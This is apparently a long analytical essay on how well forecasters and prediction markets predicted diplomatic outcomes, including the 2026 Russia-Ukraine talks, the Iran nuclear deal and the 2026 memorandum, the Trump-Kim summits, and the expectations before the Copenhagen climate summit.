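Russia, Ukraine and the United States met on 10 and 11 November. They agreed in principle on a large prisoner exchange but made no breakthrough on territory, according to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026). The American envoy Jared Kushner reported "significant progress" on security guarantees, and the Ukrainian side suggested a deal was possible by the New Year. Russia still demanded that Ukraine give up four regions, including areas under Ukrainian control, while Ukraine wanted to stop the fighting along the current front line, as UA.News' *Territories, Guarantees, and a Ceasefire* explains. Traders had been almost certain that talks would take place but doubtful of a deal by the end of the year. They were right about the talks, which gave them little reason to change their minds about a deal.

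Three weeks later, the signs Zartman would look for were still mixed. Russia had lost almost 70,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in November, according to a Western government estimate cited in ERR's *Ukraina, USA, EL ja NATO teatasid valmisolekust alustada Venemaaga rahuläbirääkimisi*. Losses on that scale could make a war seem unbearable. But Liana Fix of the Council on Foreign Relations thought Moscow still saw an advantage in its air campaign before winter, as Soha's *Nga - Ukraine* reports. If she was right, Russian leaders did not yet believe they were stuck.

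On 4 December, Ukraine, the United States and their European partners said they were "fully prepared for peace talks" (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). They asked Russia to agree on a date. France and Britain accused Moscow of stalling, and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, doubted that it was serious but said Washington would keep negotiating (Hyatt, 2026, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*). Russian attacks on Kyiv had killed at least 14 people on 2 and 3 December. Even without this news, four more weeks without a ceasefire would have lowered the probability of one by the end of the year from November's 9.5% to about 5%.

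## Domestic politics and the Iran nuclear deal

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), went through almost every stage of an agreement, from secret talks to abandonment. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, which can fuel reactors or bombs, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to lift sanctions. Some stages were much easier to forecast than others, and a forecaster who correctly predicted in 2015 that the deal would be approved could easily have been wrong about whether it would last.

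### Three missed deadlines

The talks became more promising in June 2013, when Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned on better relations with the West, unexpectedly won Iran's presidency in the first round. On 24 November, Iran and the six powers announced an interim accord. American and Iranian officials had been meeting secretly in Oman for months, so anyone forecasting from the public talks in Geneva lacked much of the evidence.

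Negotiators then missed their deadlines for a final agreement on 20 July 2014, 24 November 2014 and 30 June 2015, before announcing the JCPOA on 14 July 2015. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance of a deal by each deadline would have had a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025 on each question. The forecaster would have appeared to understand the talks very well, even though the deal came just two weeks after the last deadline.

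President Obama gave odds of a comprehensive deal but didn't say by when. In December 2013 he put them at no better than even, and in January 2015 he said they were probably less than even. He knew more about American limits than any outsider, but he was also bargaining. Low odds could help him convince Iran that he was willing to walk away and sceptics in Congress that he wasn't naive, so it is hard to treat his numbers as honest forecasts.

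### Approval in Washington and Tehran

The New York Times' *The Power of Precise Predictions* describes apocalyptic rhetoric, multimillion-dollar lobbying and a near-party-line Senate vote in Washington's fight over approving the deal. The result was still fairly easy to forecast because the rules favoured the deal. Obama did not submit it as a treaty, which would have required two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. Under a law from May 2015, Congress could block it only by passing a resolution of disapproval and then overriding his veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses.

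Just 34 senators could therefore save the deal, and the 34th declared support on 2 September. Eight days later, opponents got 58 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate and vote on the resolution. Forecasters could count declared votes in early September, which they can't do for most diplomatic outcomes.

In Tehran, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei had ordered parliament to vote on the deal. Good Judgment Open's *Will the Iranian Parliament approve the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) opened on 14 September and closed on 13 October, the day parliament approved the deal. The final forecast from 145 people was 96% for approval, for a Brier score of 0.0016. Some of them may have updated their forecasts after hearing the result. Even if none did, the task was similar to forecasting a central-bank decision, because a vote was already coming and there were few options.

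### The election of 2016

Because the deal was not put to the Senate as a treaty, it was easy to approve but also easy to leave. A later president could withdraw by restoring American sanctions, without asking Congress. Forecasting whether the deal would survive therefore required predicting who would win the next election and what the winner would do.

A forecaster who knew in 2015 that Donald Trump would win the 2016 election could still have expected him to keep the Iran nuclear deal. Most Republican candidates opposed the deal in 2015, but Trump said in August 2015 that he would police it strictly rather than tear it up. By March 2016 he was saying that his top priority was to dismantle it.

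Suppose that on the eve of the election a forecaster gave Trump a 30% chance of winning and a 60% chance of leaving the deal in his first term if he won, and assumed that Hillary Clinton would certainly keep it. The deal would then have had an 82% chance of lasting through the next presidential term. After Trump won, its chance would have fallen to 40%, although neither its text nor Iran's behaviour had changed. The 82% could still have been a good forecast, because the deal's survival depended on an election whose result was uncertain.

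Trump stayed in the deal for almost 16 months, so a forecast that he would leave within a year of taking office would have been wrong. The signs were clearer by spring 2018. He had replaced his secretary of state and national security adviser with opponents of the deal, Mike Pompeo and John Bolton, and had to decide by mid-May whether to renew sanctions waivers. On 25 April, after meeting Trump in Washington, President Macron of France told reporters he expected him to abandon the deal for domestic reasons. Trump withdrew on 8 May.

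Hours before Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal, GZERO Media (2018) noted that international inspectors still considered Iran to be keeping its commitments. Trump objected that the deal didn't cover long-range missiles or Iran's regional influence, and that some of its limits would expire. A forecaster who relied on inspection reports to judge whether the deal would last would have missed the risk of a US withdrawal.

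Forecasters accurately predicted what the other parties would do next. In Metaculus' *Before 8 September 2018, will any of the remaining signatories* (2018), 103 people gave a 1% chance that another party would announce its withdrawal, and none did. But the question opened in mid-July, more than two months after the American exit, when the other parties had already shown that they wanted to stay.

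### A contest between supporters and opponents

Much of the argument in 2015 was about what the deal would do. Opponents predicted that it wouldn't prevent an Iranian bomb and would put Israel at greater risk. Supporters predicted that it would stop or at least delay a bomb and make the United States more secure. Good Authority, a political science site, found that American pundits on both sides were similarly confident. Bret Stephens of the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Iran would probably get its bomb "sooner or later", a forecast that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

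Philip Tetlock and the policy writer Peter Scoblic wanted supporters and opponents of the deal to answer precise questions, arguing that people who have to make testable forecasts may become less polarised. Good Judgment Open tested this idea with *Polarization v. Prediction*, a challenge about the deal's effects on Iran, the United States and the Middle East. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their views and answered the same forecasting questions. The organisers planned to compare the two camps' accuracy and see whether forecasting moderated their opinions.

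The organisers also invited both camps to propose questions, which was sensible because a camp that writes all the questions can choose the ones that suit it. Good Judgment Open's *What questions are important for assessing the impact of the nuclear deal* (2015) asked for relevant, falsifiable questions with a realistic time horizon. People said how optimistic they were about the deal when they suggested a question, so that the organisers could tell which camp it came from.

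The challenge closed in October 2016, and its page gives no result for either test. The opinion threads are a poor substitute. Final optimism in the thread on questions was 60%, and final approval in Good Judgment Open's *(Opinion) Do you approve or disapprove of the Iranian nuclear deal?* (2016) was 85 out of 100. The approval figure suggests that supporters outnumbered opponents, which would have made the two groups harder to compare. The difference between the two figures doesn't show that forecasting made people like the deal more, because optimism and approval are different and the same people may not have answered both threads.

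Another thread, Good Judgment Open's *What news stories have prompted you to reassess your opinion* (2015), invited participants to post a story and say how much it had changed their minds. The final figure was 50%, which meant no change.

Trump's withdrawal made the original argument almost impossible to settle, because both camps had predicted what would happen with the deal in force, and it was fully in force for less than two and a half years. Opponents can point to Iran's later enrichment and the war of 2026, but supporters can answer that both came after the United States left.

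### Talks on a return

Joe Biden took office in 2021 having promised to rejoin the deal if Iran resumed complying with it. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2022, will the U.S. officially rejoin the JCPOA?* (2021) opened that February and closed as No with a final forecast of 0%. The final forecast is not evidence of skill, because by the last day forecasters could see that no return was imminent. Their forecasts from April, when talks began in Vienna, or from June, when Iran elected the hardliner Ebrahim Raisi, would be a better test.

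Iranian and American officials disagreed about how close they were to a deal. At a conference in Doha in March 2022, Kamal Kharazi, an adviser to Iran's Supreme Leader, called a deal imminent, while the American envoy Robert Malley said he couldn't be confident of that. Malley's caution proved right, since the talks stalled that September. But their governments were still negotiating, and both men had reasons besides accuracy for how optimistic they sounded in public.

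Iran had asked for a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under its next president, but Biden had no power to give one. Fearon described this kind of commitment problem. The 2016 election ended American participation in the first deal and made a second deal worth less to Iran.

Iran stopped carrying out its commitments but did not formally leave the deal. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *will Iran announce that it will leave the JCPOA* (2023) counted only an announcement of departure before 2025, not a failure to observe the limits. The crowd's probability of an announcement fell from about 6% in January 2024 to 1% late that year, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. Iran made no such announcement.

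RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What's next for the Iran nuclear deal?* quotes an expert, Kimberly Donovan of the Atlantic Council, who put the chance of Iran leaving at 25 to 30%, compared with the crowd's 6%. If her estimate covered the same period as the crowd's, the fact that Iran did not leave favours the crowd's forecast over hers by a factor of only about 1.3.

The same crowd gave a 3% chance that a party to the deal would bring back UN sanctions, a step known as snapback, by the end of 2024. None did, but Britain, France and Germany brought the sanctions back in September 2025, weeks before their right to do so expired. The forecast was right for its deadline but would have badly misled a company planning to invest in Iran over several years.

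### Why 40% and 1% were not rival forecasts in 2025

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks with Iran, mediated by Oman. In Metaculus' *Will the United States and Iran announce a new nuclear deal* (2025), 79 people gave a 40% chance of a deal before 1 July. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States and Iran announce a new nuclear deal* (2025) ended with a crowd forecast of 1% for a deal before 1 August. The two countries reached no deal by either deadline, but the lower forecast alone doesn't show that the RAND crowd understood the talks much better.

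The two numbers don't support that conclusion, because they come from different points in the talks. The Metaculus question was open only on 15 May, 47 days before its deadline, whereas RAND's 1% was the last figure before its question closed. A 40% chance over 47 days equals a constant chance of about 1.1% per day. A forecaster who assumed that daily chance throughout would have given a deal before 1 August a 57% chance in mid-May and a 1% chance on 31 July, the same as the RAND crowd's final figure.

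Few people can have stayed that optimistic after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later. The Metaculus forecasters could not update their forecasts because their question had already closed.

RAND's criteria were also strict, requiring both governments to confirm a finalised nuclear agreement and excluding frameworks, agreements in principle and memorandums of understanding. A fair comparison of the crowds would need forecasts made on the same day, for the same deadline and under the same rules, and even then a single outcome would be little evidence of which crowd forecasts better.

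### The memorandum of June 2026

The exclusion of memorandums mattered a year later. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, and on 14 June Washington and Tehran announced a 14-point memorandum of understanding that Pakistan had helped broker.

American officials read the text to reporters, and *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) reproduced its opening points. The two countries declared an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations. The United States promised to lift its naval blockade within 30 days, and Iran promised to use its best efforts to let commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz without charge for 60 days. They gave themselves 60 days, extendable by mutual consent, to reach a final deal.

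The memorandum included some nuclear terms. Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), and Washington would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. WAM's *US, Iran sign agreement to end war* (2026) adds that Iran promised not to pursue nuclear weapons and to place part of its uranium under international supervision. Yet Sam's *US-Iran Memorandum Won't Be Signed On Sunday* (2026) reported that days earlier Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman had said the document was about ending the war, not about the nuclear programme.

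News reports disagreed on when the signing took place. Turan (2026) reports in *US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz* that an American official said on 15 June that Trump, Vice President Vance and the speaker of Iran's parliament had already signed. Two days later, AP described a signing planned for that Friday. On 18 June, WAM reported that Trump and Iran's President Pezeshkian had signed remotely. A forecasting question about whether the deal would be signed by 16 June would have been very hard to resolve.

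Forecasters had been answering several versions of the question. Manifold, the play-money market, required a formal and binding accord by the end of June, according to a copy of its *US* question on a nuclear deal. Polymarket's contract had the same deadline but required only a publicly announced mutual agreement about Iran's nuclear research or weapons development, according to the rules in Struct's *US-Iran nuclear deal by June 30?*. Orrery's *US-Iran nuclear deal by June 30?* gives one price for that contract, and Blockchain News' *US-Iran talks edge toward framework; Polymarket traders price June 30 deadline*, a weaker source, gives a later one.

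After the announcement, Polymarket added contracts on the final deal that the memorandum was supposed to produce. Their prices appear in copies of Polymarket's *US-Iran Final Nuclear Deal by…?* (2026) and in Orrery's *US-Iran Final Nuclear Deal by December 31, 2026?*

| Where the figure appears | Date of forecast | What had to happen | Deadline in 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | About 9 May | Formal, binding nuclear accord | 30 June | 33% |
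| Orrery | 18 May | Any announced nuclear agreement | 30 June | 21% |
| Blockchain News | About 14 June | Any announced nuclear agreement | 30 June | 63.5% |
| Polymarket | About 23 June | Final deal | 30 June | 1% |
| Polymarket | About 23 June | Final deal | 31 August | 28% |
| Orrery | 28 June | Final deal | 31 December | 45% |

The probabilities for 30 June fell from 63.5% to 1% in little more than a week because they came from contracts with different terms. Traders in the looser contract could hope that the memorandum would count, while the later contract required a final deal, which the two governments had given themselves until August to reach. The May figures are harder to explain. The binding accord on Manifold had a higher probability than any agreement at all on Polymarket, though it should have been less likely. News in the nine days between the two figures could explain this,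 or Manifold's forecasters may have paid more attention to the title than to the rules.

*US-Iran nuclear deal?* (2026), by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, examined the wording of a similar Kalshi contract, which required both sanctions relief and verifiable nuclear restrictions. FutureSearch judged that the memorandum provided the relief but not the restrictions, and gave a 7% chance of a qualifying deal before August. Polymarket's price implied a 5% chance of a final deal by 31 July. Neither deal was reached in time.

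A generous reading prevailed in the dispute over Polymarket's contract on a "permanent peace deal", with 99% of the voting power supporting Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal*. Trump meanwhile told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them".

### A collapse without an election

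Militants opposed to the JCPOA threatened to lynch Iran's foreign minister when he returned from Vienna with it in 2015, and similar groups chanted death threats against the negotiators in 2026. *Tehran's familiar battle lines return over deal with US* (Turani, 2026) compares the new Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei's cautious backing of the 2026 memorandum with his father's handling of the JCPOA. The protests stopped neither agreement, so a forecaster should have given them less weight than the Supreme Leader's consent.

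The memorandum failed over a shipping clause, which gave Iran a vaguely defined role in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Business Standard's *60-day deadline for Iran peace deal is expiring. Here's where things stand*. About a week after the signing, Iran began firing on ships that used a route under American military oversight along the coast of Oman. The United States struck Iran, cancelled the waivers that let it sell oil and restored the blockade. The 45% price for a final deal by the end of the year dates from around when the shooting started.

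Traders paid close attention to the official timetable. On the Polymarket ladder, the chance of a final deal was 14% by 13 August and 22% by 18 August, so more than a quarter of the 28% chance for the whole summer fell in those five days. The 60-day period ended on 17 August. By then, Trump and Iran's leaders had both said that the agreement was basically dead, Boxerman reported in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal*. Iran's Foreign Ministry spokesman said that negotiations on the final deal had never begun, according to The American Conservative's *U.S.–Iran MOU Deadline Expires*. The official deadline was a reasonable guide to when a deal might come, but only if the parties were talking.

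The memorandum fell apart while the leaders who approved it were still in power, so a change of president does not explain its failure. The JCPOA, by contrast, was a detailed agreement that became vulnerable when another president took office. The memorandum's negotiators had left the hardest questions for later, so its signing was weak evidence that the two governments had found terms both could accept.

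The American congressional elections due in November still affected the bargaining. Boxerman reported that, with the vote approaching, Iran's leaders were betting that their country could endure economic pain longer than the United States could. Al-Ahed News' *Araghchi* reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi later said Iran had submitted a plan for reopening the strait about ten days before the vote and received no positive response. He also said that the memorandum was no longer in effect.

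On 1 December, Trump said that he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form", IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'* reported. Qatar's Foreign Ministry said the same day that the parties were still exchanging messages. Three days later, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Both governments could have said these things to get better terms, so the refusals alone don't rule out a later deal. The blockade and the attacks on shipping are better evidence that neither side was ready to sign one before the end of the year.

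## Summits decided by two leaders: the United States and North Korea, 2018–2019

Leaders can meet without settling the kind of terms that held up the Iran talks. Donald Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un met three times between June 2018 and June 2019, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons throughout. Forecasters found it much easier to predict whether North Korea would disarm than whether the leaders would meet, but commentary on the summits often treated the two as one question.

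### From threats to an invitation

In 2017 North Korea tested three intercontinental missiles, and Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". That November, more than 400 officials, academics and other experts answered a Council on Foreign Relations survey about possible conflicts in the coming year. They rated the likelihood of a military conflict involving North Korea as "moderate", which *Preventive Priorities Survey 2018* (Stares, 2017) defines as about an even chance. Good Judgment Open's *When will a confrontation involving the national military forces of North Korea* (2017) asked when a clash with South Korea, the United States or Japan would kill at least one person. No such clash had happened when the question closed in October 2018. An even chance was probably too high, but a year without a conflict is only 1.8 times as likely if the chance of conflict was 10% as if it was 50%.

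South Korea had predicted, more hopefully, that the North would explore talks with the United States in 2018. Stover (2018) noted on 2 January that this hadn't happened and that Kim had approached only Seoul. Just over nine weeks later, the White House confirmed that Trump had accepted an invitation to meet Kim. The news "stunned the world", according to Fortune's *Trump Has Agreed to Meet North Korea's Kim Jong Un. Now What?* (2018). No sitting American president had ever met a North Korean leader, and Kim had not met any foreign leader since taking power, as Einbinder (2018) pointed out in *Q&A*.

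Forecasters disagreed widely about whether the meeting would happen. On 9 March, the bookmaker Paddy Power's odds implied a 36% chance that Trump and Kim would not meet in 2018, according to Quartz's *Trump's flip-flop on the North Korea summit shows why he's a blessing* (2018). The implied chance of a meeting was therefore about 64%, or slightly more after allowing for the bookmaker's profit margin.

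The crowd answering Good Judgment Open's *Will President Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un meet* (2018) was far more sceptical than the bookmaker. For the first month, it gave a meeting before 1 July only about a 10% chance, according to InsideHook's *The "Herd" Didn't Think the Trump-Kim Summit Would Happen* (2018). The earlier deadline explains part of the gap. Spreading the bookmaker's 64% evenly over the rest of the year gives about 25% by 1 July. But the two governments were tentatively planning to meet in May, so the estimate for 1 July should be higher than 25%, which makes the crowd's 10% look even lower.

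### A cancelled summit that went ahead

The crowd became more confident in late April, after Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, had secretly met Kim and North Korea had said it was suspending its nuclear and long-range missile tests. On 10 May Trump announced that he would meet Kim in Singapore. (The question listed ten possible locations, and Singapore wasn't among them.)

The plan nearly collapsed two weeks later. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, had angered North Korea by suggesting that it follow Libya's example of disarmament. On 22 May, Trump said there was "a very substantial chance" that the summit wouldn't work out, as Davies (2018) reports in *President Trump Casts Doubt on North Korea Summit*. South Korea's national security adviser put the chance that it would go ahead as scheduled at 99.9%, according to Synergia Foundation's *Kim-Trump summit in question?*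 Both forecasters had a stake in the outcome. Trump could cancel the summit himself and gained leverage by seeming ready to, while the South Korean government badly wanted it to happen.

Trump cancelled the summit on 24 May, blaming North Korea's "open hostility" in a letter quoted in MPR News' *President Trump cancels North Korean summit* (2018). The next day he said it might still take place, and on 1 June he confirmed that it would. The leaders met on 12 June, the original date, so even the 99.9% forecast came true.

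| Date in 2018 | Forecaster | Question | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Paddy Power | Trump and Kim meet in 2018 | 64% | Yes |
| 21 March to late April | Good Judgment Open | They meet before 1 July | 10% | Yes |
| 30 April | Good Judgment Open | They meet before 1 July | 50% | Yes |
| 10 May | Good Judgment Open | They meet before 1 July | 99% | Yes |
| 25 May | Good Judgment Open | They meet before 1 July | 2% | Yes |
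| 31 May | Good Judgment Open | They meet before 1 July | 50% | Yes |
| 2 June | BetDSI, a bookmaker | They meet in 2018 | 60% | Yes |
| About 10 June | Good Judgment Open | They meet before 1 July | 99% | Yes |

The Good Judgment Open crowd's forecasts from the first month alone were enough to raise its average Brier score over the question's 82 days to at least 0.30, which is worse than forecasting 50% every day.

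The swings in May are a separate problem, because they mean the crowd was almost certainly overconfident on 10 May, on 25 May or on both dates. If 99% was the right forecast on 10 May, there was only about a 1% chance that later news would justify lowering it to 2%. From 2%, there was only about a 2% chance of a justified rise back to 99%, because if such rises were more common, more than 2% of events given a 2% chance would happen. The chance of both moves being justified is about 1 in 5,000.

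Forecasters could have given less weight to Trump's letter cancelling the summit. *US-North Korea dialogue may outlast sunken summit* (2018) appeared the day after he sent it, and the dialogue did continue. Marc Koehler of Good Judgment Inc., the Good Judgment Project's commercial successor, told InsideHook that his superforecasters were also very sceptical of a meeting in May, but that their forecasts generally swing less than the public crowd's. He said they take a longer view instead of reacting to each day's news, and ask what officials on both sides are doing. White House staff were still preparing for the summit after Trump called it off.

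Metaculus' *Will Kim Jong-un meet the head of government from any G7 nation* (2018) opened on 26 May and covered meetings before 15 June. The final forecast was 96%, but the community's score was only about what a constant forecast of 54% would have earned.

### Hanoi and the border

In Singapore, Kim pledged to move towards complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, and Trump promised to guarantee North Korea's security, according to The Japan Times (2018). Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, had predicted much the same two days earlier in Politico Magazine's *A Bettor's Guide to the Trump-Kim Summit* (2018). He expected a statement of broad principles, with the details left to officials. He ruled out both an agreement on complete and verified disarmament and Trump walking away because Kim refused to promise anything.

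The second summit took place, but later than reports had suggested. In August 2018, a source close to North Korea's position saw a "strong possibility" of one before the end of the year, according to OODA Loop's *'Strong possibility' of second Trump-Kim summit before year's end* (2018). The White House did not announce the summit until 18 January 2019, and set it for late February (Reints, 2019, *Trump to Meet With North Korean Leader Kim Jong Un Again*).

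*The National Interest*, an American magazine, collected 76 expert forecasts for that summit, held in Hanoi. In *North Korea and America's Second Summit*, Robert de Neufville said that North Korea would not give up its nuclear weapons any time soon and put the chance of a formal declaration in 2019 at "maybe" 15%. According to Eurasia Group's *The quick read on the Trump-Kim summit in Hanoi* (2019), people had worried before the summit that Trump would concede too much. The summit ended abruptly without any agreement. A forecaster could therefore have been right that North Korea wouldn't disarm and still have been wrong about how the summit would end.

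Four months later, Trump and Kim met again at Panmunjom, on the border between the two Koreas. Trump had proposed the meeting on Twitter only the day before, so forecasters had almost no time to react. That September, Trump said another meeting was possible in 2019, according to NK News' *Trump says he's open to meeting Kim Jong Un again this year* (2019), but none took place.

The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed experts again before the Hanoi summit, and they thought it moderately likely that the nuclear talks would collapse in 2019 and tension would return. That forecast is hard to score because the talks failed in February but the leaders met again in June.

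### Were experts wrong about the meeting and right about the weapons?

The evidence that experts misjudged how likely the meeting was is weak. The lowest early probability came from a public crowd. Mathews (2018), in *Jaw-Jaw Better Than War-War*, called the meeting "uncertain at best" on 20 April, which seems fair for a summit that Trump later cancelled and revived. Allison had been predicting since April that Trump and Kim would jointly announce a "big win", so he evidently expected them to meet. The November 2017 survey covered only violent conflicts, so it can't show whether its experts would have dismissed a summit.

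Most experts were right to doubt that Kim would disarm. In PBS's *What do experts think of Trump's plan to meet with Kim* (2018), the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis argued that Kim wanted Trump to treat him as an equal and did not intend to give up his weapons. Daniel Russel, a former American official, called a breakthrough leading to disarmament "an extreme long shot" in Asia Society's *Trump-Kim Nuclear Breakthrough an 'Extreme Long Shot'*. In *Perception and Misperception on the Korean Peninsula*, Jervis and Rapp Hooper thought Kim was willing to meet Trump but unlikely to give up his weapons.

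Allison reported, however, that some hawkish experts in Washington had bet in April 2018 on full disarmament, and that several of them tried to reduce their bets in the week before the Singapore summit.

Getting the second question right did not take much expertise. In April 2018, 67% of Americans thought disarmament unlikely, and 53% thought so after the Singapore summit, according to polls reported by Good Morning America. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *American, South Korean Publics Doubtful about Talks with North Korea* (2019) reports that by January 2019, 74% of Americans had little or no confidence that the talks would lead North Korea to disarm. Disarmament also had little precedent, since Allison could name only one country, South Africa, that had built nuclear weapons and then eliminated them.

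The experts' wording also makes their forecasts impossible to compare with each other. "An extreme long shot" could mean 1% or 10%, and claims that Kim will never disarm have no deadline. A better test would be a question about a step between meeting and disarming. Just before the Hanoi summit, Good Judgment Open asked whether experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency or certain other bodies would visit North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site before 1 October 2019 (*Before 1 October 2019, will nuclear experts from the IAEA*, 2019). None did, but the final forecast of 0% is again no evidence of skill.

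Surveys about policy can't replace forecasts either, because what experts want governments to attempt can differ from what they expect to happen. In Kafura's *Expert Panel Survey*, conducted after the Hanoi summit, 15 of 28 foreign policy experts wanted the United States to shift its focus from denuclearisation to limiting North Korea's arsenal. Ten preferred to keep denuclearisation as the goal, but one of them considered it "possible, if not probable".

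### Why it was easier to meet than to disarm

No sitting US president had met a North Korean leader in the 70 years since the state's founding in 1948. Based on that record, Laplace's rule gives a 1.4% chance of a meeting in 2018. But the record mostly reflects the choices of earlier presidents, and Trump could decide differently without asking Congress. Frank Aum, a North Korea specialist at the government-funded US Institute of Peace, explained in March 2018 that major agreements usually begin with talks between lower-level officials. Trump instead accepted the meeting first and left the officials to negotiate afterwards.

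Both leaders also had personal reasons to meet. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2018), Trump wanted acclaim and a place in history, and Kim wanted respect. They could get much of this from the meeting itself, even if neither conceded anything on weapons, so both could accept a meeting on many different terms (a wide bargaining range, in bargaining theory).

There may have been no disarmament deal that both sides would accept, however friendly the meeting. American intelligence chief Dan Coats told the Senate that North Korea's leaders saw nuclear weapons as "critical to regime survival". GZERO Media's *The Summit Plummet* traces the May cancellation to incompatible ideas of denuclearisation. North Korea meant giving up weapons gradually in return for benefits along the way, while Washington wanted disarmament before it lifted sanctions.

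The meeting itself was therefore weak evidence that Kim would disarm. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 5% chance that Kim was prepared to disarm, a 95% chance that he would meet Trump if he was prepared to, and an 80% chance that he would meet Trump if he wasn't. Learning that they had met should raise the forecaster's 5% estimate only to about 6%.

Some gamblers may have expected much more from the summit. Partridge reports in *Betting on politics* that Paddy Power's odds implied about a 62% chance that Trump would win the Nobel Peace Prize. The Nobel committee could have rewarded the meeting without waiting for disarmament, but Trump didn't win the prize in 2018 or 2019.

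Trump's willingness to meet may have made a deal harder. Ian Bremmer (2019), another of the magazine's 76 forecasters, argued before Hanoi that Kim had no reason to change his behaviour if Trump would meet him "no matter what". Some analysts quoted by Good Morning America thought Trump's early promise of a second summit had undercut his own negotiators, because North Korea could wait to bargain with him directly. If they were right, forecasters who thought another summit likely had reason to expect less from the officials preparing it.

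### One pair of leaders

Trump and Kim may have been unusual, and their three meetings may amount to little more than one case. Forecasts about Kim and South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, provide some comparison. Good Judgment Open's *Will Kim Jong-un and Moon Jae-in meet before 1 November 2018?* (2017) opened during the threats of 2017 and closed as Yes the following April, with a final forecast of 90%. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2019, will South Korean President Moon Jae-in visit Pyongyang?* (2018) closed as Yes with a final forecast of 93%. These meetings also moved quickly from improbable to real, but they are not independent evidence about other leaders, because Kim took part in both sets of talks and the two were closely linked.

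The case is also well known because the summit happened, so forecasters can easily generalize too much from it. Good Judgment Open's *Will President Trump and North Korea's Kim Jong Un meet* (2020) was about the same two men and closed as No. A forecaster who had concluded from 2018 that a meeting between them always deserved a high probability would have done badly on it. In 2026 the Korea specialist Bruce Klingner put the chance of another meeting at "slim to none", according to The Korea Times' *Expert says chance of Trump-Kim meeting is 'slim to none'*. He added that it could still happen if Washington set low enough requirements for it, which was largely up to Trump.

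The three summits show that leaders can break with decades of practice in a few weeks. We can't infer from them how often leaders who have that power use it, what probability a forecaster should give to the next unprecedented meeting, or whether summits are a bad way to negotiate. After Hanoi, the political scientist Peter Feaver wrote in response to Kafura's survey that Trump had tested whether diplomacy between leaders would produce good results without adequate staff work, and concluded, "We now know that it won't." But de Neufville observed that 25 years of talks, most of them between officials, had not persuaded North Korea to give up any important part of its weapons programme either. Better preparation might have prevented the collapse in Hanoi without making Kim any more willing to disarm.

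## Expectations before the Copenhagen and Paris climate summits

UN climate conferences have fixed dates, so forecasters mainly have to predict what the delegates will agree on. In Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to produce the binding treaty they had spent two years negotiating. In Paris in December 2015, they adopted an agreement that almost every state later joined. The Paris result was easier to foresee, largely because the organisers had stopped asking governments for commitments they were likely to refuse.

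### How expectations fell before Copenhagen

At a conference in Bali in 2007, governments gave themselves two years to agree on what would follow the first phase of the Kyoto Protocol, which limited developed countries' emissions until 2012. Spak writes in *Copenhagen Success and Failure* that environmentalists at the time expected Copenhagen to produce a legally binding treaty.

Outside observers doubted that the Copenhagen summit would produce a comprehensive treaty, months before officials admitted it was unlikely. *A climate for change* (2009), a Los Angeles Times editorial from 4 June, was already pessimistic. In August, Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations called the odds of a comprehensive treaty that December "vanishingly small", according to Grist's *Lower expectations for Copenhagen says Foreign Affairs journal* (2009). He thought reaching one the following year would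 also be "an extraordinary challenge", as quoted by E-International Relations. Both forecasts held up, and the second was bolder because it gave governments another year.

Legal Planet's *Cap-and-Trade* (2009) reported that on 24 July 2009, traders on the prediction market Intrade gave the United States a 20% chance of adopting a cap-and-trade scheme for emissions by the end of that year and a 50% chance by the end of 2010. The United States had never ratified Kyoto, and its negotiators were wary of promising cuts that Congress might not deliver. The 20% was therefore a rough upper limit on the chance that the United States would accept binding cuts in Copenhagen. Congress had passed no cap-and-trade law by the end of 2010.

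Political leaders sounded much more hopeful. Levi, in *Copenhagen's Inconvenient Truth*, quotes the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, urging governments to "seal the deal". The Mail & Guardian reported that Britain's prime minister, Gordon Brown, insisted there could be no plan B. The leaders meant these statements to help bring about a treaty. A leader who privately gave it a 10% chance would have had good reason not to say so, since that would have made it easier for other governments to stop trying.

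Officials publicly lowered their goal for Copenhagen on 15 November. Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who would host the conference, flew to a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Singapore and proposed that Copenhagen produce a political agreement, with treaty talks to continue afterwards. The American negotiator Michael Froman said the leaders considered it "unrealistic" to expect a full, legally binding agreement before the conference began 22 days later, according to The Independent's *Leaders plan a 'two-step' environment deal*. CSIS's *The Day after Copenhagen* warned that even the political agreement would be extremely difficult to reach.

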